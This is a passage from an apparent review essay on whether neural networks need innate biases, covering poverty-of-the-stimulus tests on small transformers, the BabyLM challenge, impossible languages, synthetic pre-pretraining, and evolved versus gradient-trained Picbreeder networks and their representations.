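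The data objection therefore fails for this one task. Newborn chicks can also remember an object that has gone out of sight, which is closer to what Spelke means by core knowledge. Pandey and colleagues did not test their networks on that ability.

### The poverty of the stimulus

The best-known argument about too little data concerns grammar. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, set it out in steps that amount to this:

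1. A child has to find the correct rule of grammar among many possible ones.
2. The speech the child hears is limited and noisy, and it fits most of the competing rules as well.
3. Children reliably arrive at the correct rule anyway.
4. A general learning method could not reliably do so from the same speech.
5. Children must therefore have innate biases that are specific to language.

They state the fourth step more mildly, saying only that it isn't obvious how a general method could succeed. But the conclusion needs the stronger version, which is also the step that experiments on networks can test.

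The standard example is the yes/no question. English forms it by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front, so "The man who can swim is happy" becomes "Is the man who can swim happy?" A child who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Can the man who swim is happy?" Simple questions such as "Is the man happy?" fit both rules. By one estimate, sentences that tell the rules apart make up less than 0.1% of the speech addressed to children.

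Yang and colleagues tested three other phenomena as well:

- **Islands** are parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from. "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is fine, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not.
- **Binding** governs words like "herself". In "The boy said the girl likes herself", the word has to refer to the girl, so "himself" would be wrong.
- **Wanna** can replace "want to" in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?", where "who" is the person laughing.

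Estimates of how many words a child hears by age five range from roughly 10 to 50 million. Yang and colleagues trained GPT-2-type transformers on amounts of text in this range, about three quarters of it transcribed speech. In one version of the text, they removed the sentences that directly demonstrate the grammatical rules, so that a model could learn the rules only from related sentences. They then tested each model on pairs of sentences and counted an answer as correct if the model assigned the grammatical one a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

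The table shows models trained without the direct examples. The 5-gram model predicts each word from the four before it, so it can't represent the structure of a long sentence. The figures for children come from older studies.

| | 5-gram, 50 million words | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 50 million | Younger children | Older children |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 61% | 68% | 72% | 55–67% (age 3–4) | 78–93% (age 4–5) |
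| Yes/no questions | 57% | 56% | 54% | 38% (age 3–4½) | 80% (age 4½–6) |
| Binding | 43% | 53% | 65% | 58% (age 4–4½) | 89% (age 6–6½) |
| Wanna | 75% | 78% | 85% | no figure | no figure |

The transformer was above chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words, which Yang and colleagues take as evidence against the view that the input is too poor to learn from. But the 5-gram model did slightly better than the transformer on yes/no questions and, with 10 million words, matched it on "wanna", so scores at that level can evidently come from short-range patterns of words. The transformer's lead on islands and binding is better evidence that it learned something about structure.

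Putting the direct examples back made no consistent difference. With 50 million words, the transformer scored 54% on yes/no questions with or without them, and with 100 million words of unfiltered text it did no better than chance. The lack of direct examples therefore does not, on its own, explain the transformer's difficulty with this rule.

The children's percentages aren't directly comparable with the models', because children acted out or produced sentences, while the models compared pairs of them. The rate of improvement is more informative. On binding, children went from 58% to 89% in about two years, while the transformer reached only 73% with 100 million words. Adults are better still, with an individual preferring the expected sentence roughly 90% of the time on BLiMP, a broader test of 67,000 sentence pairs.

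The fourth step of the argument looks doubtful for syntactic islands, because a general learner made fair progress on them from related sentences alone. These results give no reason to doubt the step for yes/no questions.

### The BabyLM challenge

A better-designed network might learn more from the same words. Since 2023, the BabyLM challenge has invited researchers to train the best language model they can on 10 million or 100 million words. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. Many teams gave their model easy text first, but the most effective entries changed the architecture or what the model had to predict.

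On the organisers' average of language tasks, the best new entry in the 10-million-word track scored 58.3, against 57.3 for the best earlier design. In the 100-million-word track, the best new entry scored 58.4, below the 63.0 of the previous year's winner, GPT-BERT, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. Still, some of the small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so much of grammar can be learned without internet-sized data.

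The 2026 challenge added Dutch and Chinese to English. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports the best leaderboard scores as of 6 May, using a BLiMP-style test for each language. The best English score was 80.75%, after training on about 100 million words. With 50 million words, the best scores were 81.70% in Dutch and 78.60% in Chinese. These results were interim, and the English score is below the 86% that GPT-BERT had already reached.

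#### Are the models' childhoods realistic?

Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon criticised the whole line of research in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (September 2026). They pointed out that there is no agreement on what a realistic body of text for a child would contain. Only about 19% of the winning model's text in the second challenge was transcribed speech, and a winner in the third used no speech addressed to children.

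Bazin and colleagues also object to repetition. Most of the models go through their text between three and ten times, so a model limited to 100 million words may process a billion, while a child hears each sentence once. The organisers had argued that people can keep learning from their memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that this assumption about how children learn grammar is unsupported. The third challenge did cap training at ten passes, on the grounds that dozens or hundreds would be implausible.

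How much repetition matters depends on the claim being tested. The poverty of the stimulus argument is that the sentences children hear contain too little information to learn the rules from. Rereading sentences adds no new ones, so a model that learned the rules on its tenth pass would still be evidence against that argument. It would be much weaker evidence that children learn in the same way, or that the model learns as quickly as they do.

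Another complaint is about the standard of success. Bazin and colleagues found that the best BLiMP scores were 81% with 10 million words and 86% with 100 million, still below the human level, and that most of the learning happened within the first 10 million. The best models also fill in gaps using the words on both sides, which is not how people produce sentences. Bazin and colleagues conclude that the results do not refute the poverty of the stimulus argument or show that innate grammar is necessary. They are right to ask for more than scores above chance, because the argument is about how children reliably get grammar right.

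Their last point is less convincing. They found that the share of speech in the training text had no consistent effect on scores, and inferred that networks and children must learn differently. But researchers disagree about whether speech addressed to children matters much to their learning, and Tsimane children hear very little of it. The kind of text can also make a network better at one task and worse at another, which a single average could hide. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills* (2026), models trained on 10 million words of BabyLM text scored 7 to 8 points higher on BLiMP than matching models trained on Britannica, but 17 to 22 points lower on entity tracking, a task such as working out what is in each box after someone has moved things around.

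### Impossible languages

If children have innate biases about grammar, some languages should be very hard for them to learn. Linguists call these impossible languages, and a typical example has a rule that depends on counting words. Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in 2023 that systems like ChatGPT learn possible and impossible languages equally easily. If that were so, networks would be learning English without the bias that Chomsky attributes to people.

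In 2024, Julie Kallini and colleagues compared how well GPT-2 models learn English and altered versions of it. Some versions shuffled the words of each sentence, some reversed them, and some put a verb's ending several words after the verb. The models learned ordinary English most efficiently. Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald, who both worked on the study, later cited it and similar results to argue that transformers have biases that fit human language.

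Bowers and Mitchell (2025), in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language*, interpret the same experiments differently. The hardest language in Kallini's study shuffled the words at random, so it had no word order to learn. The next hardest used a different fixed shuffle for every sentence length, which amounts to many languages at once. The models learned several of the others almost as easily as English, including one with partly reversed sentences that Mitchell and Bowers had devised in 2020. They think the failures prove little, because every learner does badly on something by the no-free-lunch theorem. They think the successes are the important evidence, because a model of human learning should find those languages hard too.

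A little information theory helps to sort out which failures matter. For any two words X and Y,

*H(X) + H(Y | X) = H(Y) + H(X | Y)*

where H is uncertainty, and the bar means "once you know". The total uncertainty in a sentence is therefore the same in either direction, and an ideal predictor would do equally well on English and on English backwards. Any fixed, reversible reordering has this property. Random shuffling does not, because it adds up to 6.9 bits of pure noise to a sentence of five different words (log₂ of the 120 possible orders). No learner could avoid a higher loss on that, so Bowers and Mitchell are right to discount it.

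They are less clearly right about the shuffle that depends on sentence length. An ideal predictor would do as well on the shuffled sentences as on the originals, so the models' difficulty does reveal a bias. That bias may not be about grammar, since a learner with a general preference for simple solutions would also find one word order easier than dozens.

Reversal is a cleaner test, but the results conflict. *Large language models are not about natural language* (Bolhuis, Moro and colleagues, 2025) cites two recent studies in which language models did not distinguish normal English from reversed English. But *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (Wang and Ma, 2026) found that a small GPT-2 had up to 2.25 times as much loss on reversed sentences as on normal ones. LSTMs, an older, recurrent design, showed little difference in the same experiments. GPT-2 also had more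 difficulty with a rule that placed "not" according to whether the number of words was odd or even, but the effect appeared on a small set of simple sentences and nearly vanished on BabyLM text. Wang and Ma trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be chance. Architecture may explain part of the disagreement, since the 2020 study by Mitchell and Bowers also used recurrent networks.

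Reversed English isn't an ideal example of an impossible language either, because reversing a sentence keeps the words of each phrase together and so preserves much of the hierarchy that linguists care about. Rules that count words are closer to what Chomsky had in mind, and networks seem to learn those fairly well.

#### Can people learn them?

Bolhuis and colleagues cite brain-imaging experiments in which people worked with invented rules. Rules based on phrase structure engaged a network that includes Broca's area, a region important for language, while rules based on word positions suppressed that network. They also hold that children cannot acquire patterns based on linear order.

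The imaging studies tested adults who already spoke a natural language, and a difference in which brain areas respond doesn't show that someone cannot learn a rule. Raising a child in an impossible language would test this directly, but it would be unethical. The absence of such languages might reflect an innate bias in each child, or many generations of speakers dropping whatever was awkward to learn or use.

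If Bowers and Mitchell are right that networks lack the human bias, then the bias isn't necessary for learning a natural language, because networks learn English without it. The bias could still explain why children need so much less data than networks, as Bowers and Mitchell propose. If it does, giving a network a suitable bias should let it learn from less data.

### Giving a network a head start

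In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths tried to do this with a Bayesian model, which assigns every possible language a probability before it sees any data. A model like this can learn a small artificial language from a few examples, but it is far too slow for ordinary text. McCoy and Griffiths transferred its preferences to a neural network as follows:

1. Draw an artificial language at random from the Bayesian model's prior.
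2. Have the network learn it from a small sample.
3. Adjust the network's *starting* weights so that the same training would have worked better.
4. Repeat with many other languages.

They call this distilling the prior. It has an outer and an inner loop, like Dupoux and colleagues' proposal, and the network inherits a good starting point for learning. The network could then learn new artificial languages from little data, much as the Bayesian model does, and it could also learn from real English, which the Bayesian model cannot. The starting point helped much less with English. Bowers and Mitchell say it does not make language models much more data-efficient.

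Yang and colleagues tested three other biases in models trained on 10 million words. Some models first trained on strings of matched brackets, which nest like clauses. In others, a grammatical analysis of each sentence guided the model's attention. A third group started with a strong preference for recent words, and this preference weakened during training to imitate a child's growing memory. On broad tests such as BLiMP, the grammatical guidance helped most, followed by the memory limit. None of the biases consistently closed the gap on the poverty of the stimulus tests, though grammatical guidance helped with yes/no questions and binding, and brackets combined with limited memory helped with islands.

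#### Patterns with no language in them

A useful prior might have nothing to do with grammar. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) trained language models on patterns generated by cellular automata before training them on any text. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all update at once, each following a rule based on its neighbours' states. Their grids had 12 rows and 12 columns, with ten possible states per cell, and the rule was a tiny neural network with random weights. They drew a new rule for every sequence and removed the more repetitive sequences by keeping only those that a standard compression program could not shrink below half their size.

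The model had to predict how the grid would change next. Each sequence had its own rule, so the model could succeed only by working out that rule from the steps it had already seen. The same skill is useful with text, where a reader has to pick up a writer's topic, style and notation from the page.

After training the model on 164 million tokens of these patterns, the researchers discarded its token codes, kept its other weights and trained it on text in the usual way. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. In the main experiments, perplexity was up to 6% lower than the ordinary model's, and the models reached the ordinary model's final level up to 1.6 times faster. The patterns also worked better as a first stage than 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Gains on reasoning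 tests were smaller. On school mathematics problems, for example, the share solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found similar benefits from training models on piano music or artificial grammars before training them on English, Dutch and Chinese. The best of these matched the ordinary model's final loss with about 60% as many tokens, including the non-linguistic ones. But scores on tests of grammar and comprehension changed by only about one percentage point. English Wikipedia was a far better first stage than any of the non-linguistic data.

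#### Do the gains last?

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (October 2026) found in *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* that much of the benefit depended on a weak comparison. They repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a 5.4% improvement in perplexity. Changing one setting, the size of the random numbers in the token codes at the start of training, improved the ordinary model by 9.0%. With that change, practice on cellular automata no longer made a difference.

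They next compared ways of using a fixed amount of computation. No synthetic first stage beat training only on natural text, even when the models had just 100 million tokens of text and had to train on them repeatedly. The result was the same in a run with 881 million weights and 50 billion tokens.

The models also began to get worse at predicting the synthetic patterns as soon as training on text started. Mixing the patterns in throughout training prevented this, but did not significantly improve the models' predictions of text.

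One of their results is more encouraging for nativists. When the synthetic stage was added without reducing training on text, brackets and cellular automata both helped models that had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, even with the better starting weights. The advantage was gone by a billion tokens. The comparison at equal computation is mainly what matters to an engineer with a fixed budget, but the comparison with extra computation seems more relevant to biology, because evolution doesn't use up any of a child's time for learning. A child gets about 50 to 100 million tokens of language, so a modest general prior seems to help most at the scale where nativists say learners need one.

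### Possible but slow

Yang and colleagues also tested the original GPT-2, which was trained on 40 gigabytes of text. It scored 79% on yes/no questions. GPT-5.4, a far more powerful model, scored over 90% on every part of the test. So a transformer can learn even this rule without built-in grammar.

But GPT-2's forty gigabytes of training text is roughly seven billion words, more than a hundred times what a five-year-old has heard, and it brought the model to about the level that children reach before they are six. The chick results show that networks without specific inherited structure don't always have a gap like this. Still, the gap in grammar is real, and it is a good reason to think that children have some advantage that these models lack.

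That advantage could come from richer experience rather than innate grammar. Children hear tone of voice, see what people are talking about, and get answers when they speak, while most of these models had only text. In BabyLM, the best language score was 63.0 for models trained on text alone, 55.8 for models that also had pictures, and 54.4 for models that learned from a teacher's feedback. Blind children learn to talk without seeing, so the result for pictures may not matter much. The feedback result is hard to interpret because the teacher was another language model, which is a poor substitute for a parent trying to understand the child.

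## Do evolved and trained networks differ inside?

A network could match a child's grammar but work quite differently inside, and that might affect what it can learn next. We can't tell whether evolution causes such differences by comparing brains with language models, because the two differ in so many other ways. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) made a much narrower comparison between small networks that draw the same picture.

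The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, each drawn by its own network, and chose one or more as parents. The software made the next generation by changing the parents' weights and occasionally adding units or connections, so networks that started small grew over time. Nobody set a target, so someone breeding pictures of an egg could switch to teapots if one appeared.

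Each network generates its picture one pixel at a time. Its main inputs are the pixel's coordinates, x and y, and its distance from the centre, √(x² + y²). Its outputs are the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. The finished picture contains the network's output for every pixel, so it shows everything the network can do.

Researchers can also view any single unit as a picture by recording its activity at every pixel. A unit that computes e^(−x²), for example, has the same activity at x and −x, so its picture is symmetrical. Anything that later units compute from it alone will be symmetrical too.

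Kumar and colleagues took a Picbreeder network that draws a skull and rearranged it into standard layers without changing what it computed. They then used gradient descent to train a second network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to produce the same colour at each pixel, and the two skulls looked identical.

The two networks' units differed. In the evolved network, symmetry appeared in the early layers, and separate units corresponded to the skull's overall shape, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, units showed irregular patches, and the two sides of the skull did not match until the output layer.

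Changing one weight at a time also had very different effects in the two networks. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the skull's mouth, and another made it wink. In the trained network, changing a weight distorted the picture in ways that made no sense as changes to a face. The researchers selected these examples but published the results for every weight, and they found similar differences for images of a butterfly and an apple.

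### Fractured and factored representations

Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a **fractured entangled representation**. It is fractured because separate mechanisms handle what could be a single regularity, such as the skull's symmetry. It is entangled because changing one feature disturbs others that should be independent. The opposite is a **unified factored representation**, which encodes each regularity once, reuses it, and keeps independent features separate.

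The function |x|, which removes a number's minus sign, gives a simple example. These two formulas produce the same outputs when k, a and b are all 1:

- *k·[max(0, x) + max(0, −x)]*
- *a·max(0, x) + b·max(0, −x)*

Changing k alters the slope on both sides of zero, so the function stays symmetrical, whereas changing a alters only the right side. The second formula is fractured in this sense, although nobody could tell from its outputs.

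Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network had tidy features spread across several units, which looking at units one by one would miss. They looked for the main patterns across groups of units and changed many weights at once in random directions. The trained network still looked disorganised, while the evolved network's skull image varied in meaningful ways.

### What the comparison isolates

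The evolved and trained networks had the same layout and produced the same final picture, but selection was only one of several differences in how they were made. Picbreeder's search had no fixed goal, while gradient descent had to match a finished skull from the start. Picbreeder's networks also started simple and grew, and people chose the parents. People tend to like symmetry, which appeared in the skull's ancestry between the 20th and 36th iterations, long before the skull did.

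Picbreeder also gave networks an advantage if their altered copies were interesting, since users would probably stop breeding a lineage whose offspring were all shapeless. Selection therefore acted on how a network's image changed when the network was altered, as well as on the image itself. The loss in gradient descent measured only the image's colours, so training did not favour networks in which changing a weight would open a mouth in the image.

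The choice of target helped the evolved network too. The skull came from Picbreeder, so a compact, well-organised solution certainly existed, which we can't assume for an arbitrary photograph. The trained network was also trained on only one skull. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might lead a network to learn symmetry, but they did not test this.

Akarsh Kumar and his colleagues expect fracture whenever a search pursues one fixed objective, whether or not it uses gradient descent. Their evidence is a 2011 study by Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley, who used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce Picbreeder images automatically, without people choosing among the results. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. That hints at fracture, though a large network isn't necessarily fractured. If this reading is correct, selection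 in the narrow sense is not enough to produce a well-organised network.

### When modules evolve

Older experiments support that conclusion. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon evolved circuits of NAND units to compute a function of four inputs. With a fixed goal, the circuits that evolved could do the job but had no clear modules. Kashtan and Alon then switched every 20 generations between two goals:

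- *(x XOR y) AND (z XOR w)*
- *(x XOR y) OR (z XOR w)*

Both goals need the same two XOR (exclusive "or") results and differ only in how they combine them. A circuit with a separate module for each XOR can therefore adapt by changing its last step when the goal switches, and modular circuits evolved. Switching between goals that had no parts in common did not produce modular circuits, and the modules tended to disappear once the goal stopped changing.

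Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson found in 2013 that a cost on connections could produce modules even when the goal stayed the same. Their networks saw eight pixels and had to decide whether there was an object on both the left and the right. The researchers measured modularity with

*Q = share of connections within modules − share expected by chance*

A network made of two equal and completely separate halves would have a modularity score (Q) of 0.5. After 25,000 generations, the typical Q was 0.18 for networks selected for performance alone and 0.42 for those also selected for fewer connections. The left and right inputs ended up in different modules in 56% of the runs with selection for fewer connections and in none of the runs without it.

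Modularity is only part of what Kumar and colleagues mean by good organisation, because two separate modules in a network could each learn the same rule. The experiments all used evolution, so the difference in modularity must come from the pressures the networks evolved under. Animals face both pressures, since their environments change and their nerve fibres take up space and energy.

### Better organisation from gradient descent

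If the added pressures matter more than evolution, gradient descent should also produce better-organised networks under suitable conditions. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested the wiring first in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*. Kumar and colleagues had used gradient descent on layered networks with many connections that the evolved network lacked. When Do and colleagues kept the evolved wiring and retrained the remaining weights from random values, many units became symmetrical, but the result depended on the training settings and never matched the evolved network. Evolution had evidently left useful structure in both the wiring and the weights.

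They also simplified networks without knowing the evolved wiring, by repeatedly removing one of each pair of units with nearly identical activity and retraining the rest. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetrical units. To score the results, they changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed the same object. Three standard methods for removing weights scored 0 with the same number of weights left, while theirs always scored above 0.

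This score doesn't fully measure good organisation, because a weight that doesn't change the picture passes as easily as one that opens the mouth. Do and colleagues also found that the best number of layers depended on the picture, and that using three more or three fewer lowered the score. They argue from a rough mathematical count that factored solutions become a smaller share of all solutions as layers get wider. This weakens the case for relying on size, but the share doesn't determine which solution gradient descent will find.

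Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, left the wiring alone and changed the loss. They trained a second, small network to compress the first network's activity and reconstruct it, then penalised the first network for whatever the second could not reconstruct:

*total loss = task loss + λ · reconstruction error*

In one version, the second network had to compress each unit's picture into two numbers, which is much easier if the picture is regular. The researchers updated it only on the parts it already reconstructed best, to stop it from adapting to irregular activity. The main network then drew the butterfly with more symmetrical units, though not from every random starting point. It also drew the butterfly's small body slightly less accurately.

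The next test of the method was division modulo 97, a task where a transformer can memorise its training problems long before it can solve new ones. This delayed success is called grokking. The usual remedy is weight decay, which keeps pushing weights towards zero. With weight decay alone, the transformer typically needed 98,000 training steps to reach 99% accuracy on new problems. The best version of the new method cut this to 8,000, although each step took more computation.

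Part of the benefit seems to come from almost any pressure towards simplicity. In one setup, a second network with random, untrained weights cut the number of steps to 33,000. Neither this method nor Do and colleagues' required networks to reproduce, so units can become more regular without selection in the narrow sense.

### Does the organisation matter?

In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), Lehman and Stanley, two of the original researchers, tested whether a network's organisation affects what it forgets. They trained networks on only part of the skull while its mouth gradually opened and then closed, repeated this 30 times, and measured the damage to the rest of the picture. The evolved network kept the face intact, while the face drawn by the ordinarily trained network gradually broke down. The evolved networks also forgot less in three other tasks,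 involving the butterfly and the apple.

The researchers had made the open mouth by changing one weight in the evolved network, which could have favored that network in the test. But that weight was not among those that changed most during training, and adding spare units to the evolved network made it forget more, even though the same weight was still available. When an image-editing model made new pictures of an open mouth and a smaller nose, the evolved network still forgot less in the end. By pixel error, though, it did worse at first and took between 26 and 67 cycles to do better.

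The advantage also depended on what the network had to learn. All the networks forgot a great deal when the researchers trained them to paint an X on one side of the skull. A well-organised network is easier to change in ways that fit its organisation, as is a learner with a suitable inductive bias.

Lehman and Stanley then gave networks trained by gradient descent some of the same organisation. The networks forgot less in three of the four tasks when they were trained to treat pixels as similar wherever the evolved network did. In a network that drew the butterfly, rewarding internal left-right symmetry reduced forgetting by 47%, while rewarding top-bottom symmetry increased it. These results suggest that a network's organisation matters even when that organisation did not evolve. In both cases, though, the regularity came from outside the trained network, supplied by an evolved network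 in the first and by the researchers in the second.

### Evidence from larger models

The evidence for fracture in language models is less direct, because no single picture can show all of a model's behaviour. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but said that 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese made 10 animals. They infer that it used different mechanisms for different objects. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, which could mean either that it merged the mechanisms or that it learned enough separate ones.

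Inconsistent answers are weak evidence for fracture. A model with a single mechanism for addition could still fail by misreading the list of animals, and a fractured network can behave perfectly, as the skull example shows.

Studies of internal activity are more informative. Kumar and colleagues cite an analysis of the network that learned Othello, which found rules for particular squares where one general rule about trapped discs would have been enough. The transformer that predicted orbits without finding a law of gravity may be similar. But Sheppard and colleagues acknowledge that language models represent days of the week, colours and counts in orderly geometric patterns. They suggest that models may organise a subject well when they have plenty of data about it and poorly when they don't.

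Ordinary training can also produce factored representations. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), models trained to predict sequences generated by several hidden processes represented those processes separately, even when they had room for one combined representation. *Factorization Regret mediates compositional generalization in latent space* (2026) found that a fully trained recurrent network kept two hidden quantities separate, while one with a random interior mixed them up as evidence accumulated. Both studies used artificial tasks with clearly separate parts to find.

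Researchers have begun to use evolutionary methods on large models too. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, adjusted all the weights of models with billions of parameters by testing random changes. The usual update is

*θ_new = θ + α · average of (Zᵢ·εᵢ)*

where εᵢ is one random change to the weights θ, Zᵢ is how far its score was above or below average, and α sets the step size. The changed copies leave no descendants. They all contribute to one new set of weights, so the method has more in common with gradient descent than with Picbreeder. It also pursues a fixed score, and another paper states its conclusion in its title, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026). An evolutionary method therefore doesn't guarantee the resistance to forgetting that Lehman and Stanley found.

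A closer test would repeat Picbreeder without people. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) recreates Picbreeder's conditions with vision-language models choosing the pictures. The aim was to reproduce open-ended discovery, not the quality of the networks' representations, so someone would still need to examine the networks' units. Even then, the choices would come from models trained on human data.

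### Do separately trained networks converge?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on a shared representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. If it is correct, a network's representations may depend less on the process that built it than on the world it learns about.

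A common measure of similarity, called CKA, compares two networks' activity on the same inputs. In its simplest form it is

*CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)*

X and Y are tables of the two networks' activity, with one row per input and each column adjusted to average 0. The bars denote the overall size of a table. A score of 1 means the networks arrange the inputs the same way, apart from rotation and scale.

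A high similarity score doesn't show that learning made the networks alike. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), language models with random weights scored 0.864 and trained models scored 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore came from shared architecture, and training made the models less alike overall.

The answer also depends on what researchers compare. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that vision and language models represented relationships between inputs similarly, and that this similarity generally grew with the models' capacity. The similarity was much weaker when the test required distances to match more exactly. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms. The similarity between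 models may come mainly from certain words occurring together in all their training text.

Networks can converge on similar representations and still be fractured. CKA compares how networks arrange their inputs at one stage, but it doesn't show whether one mechanism or several produced that arrangement. Two networks could both represent the left and right eyes of a skull as similar, even if one of them computes each eye separately.

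Most of this evidence also compares only networks trained by gradient descent, so it can't show whether evolution would produce different representations. The main exception is evidence that compares networks with brains. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming and extends it to the human brain, but notes that different measures of similarity give inconsistent results. Similarity to the brain suggests that evolution and gradient descent can produce some of the same representations. But the similarity could also arise because brains learn during life, or because people took the photographs and wrote the text that the networks learned from.
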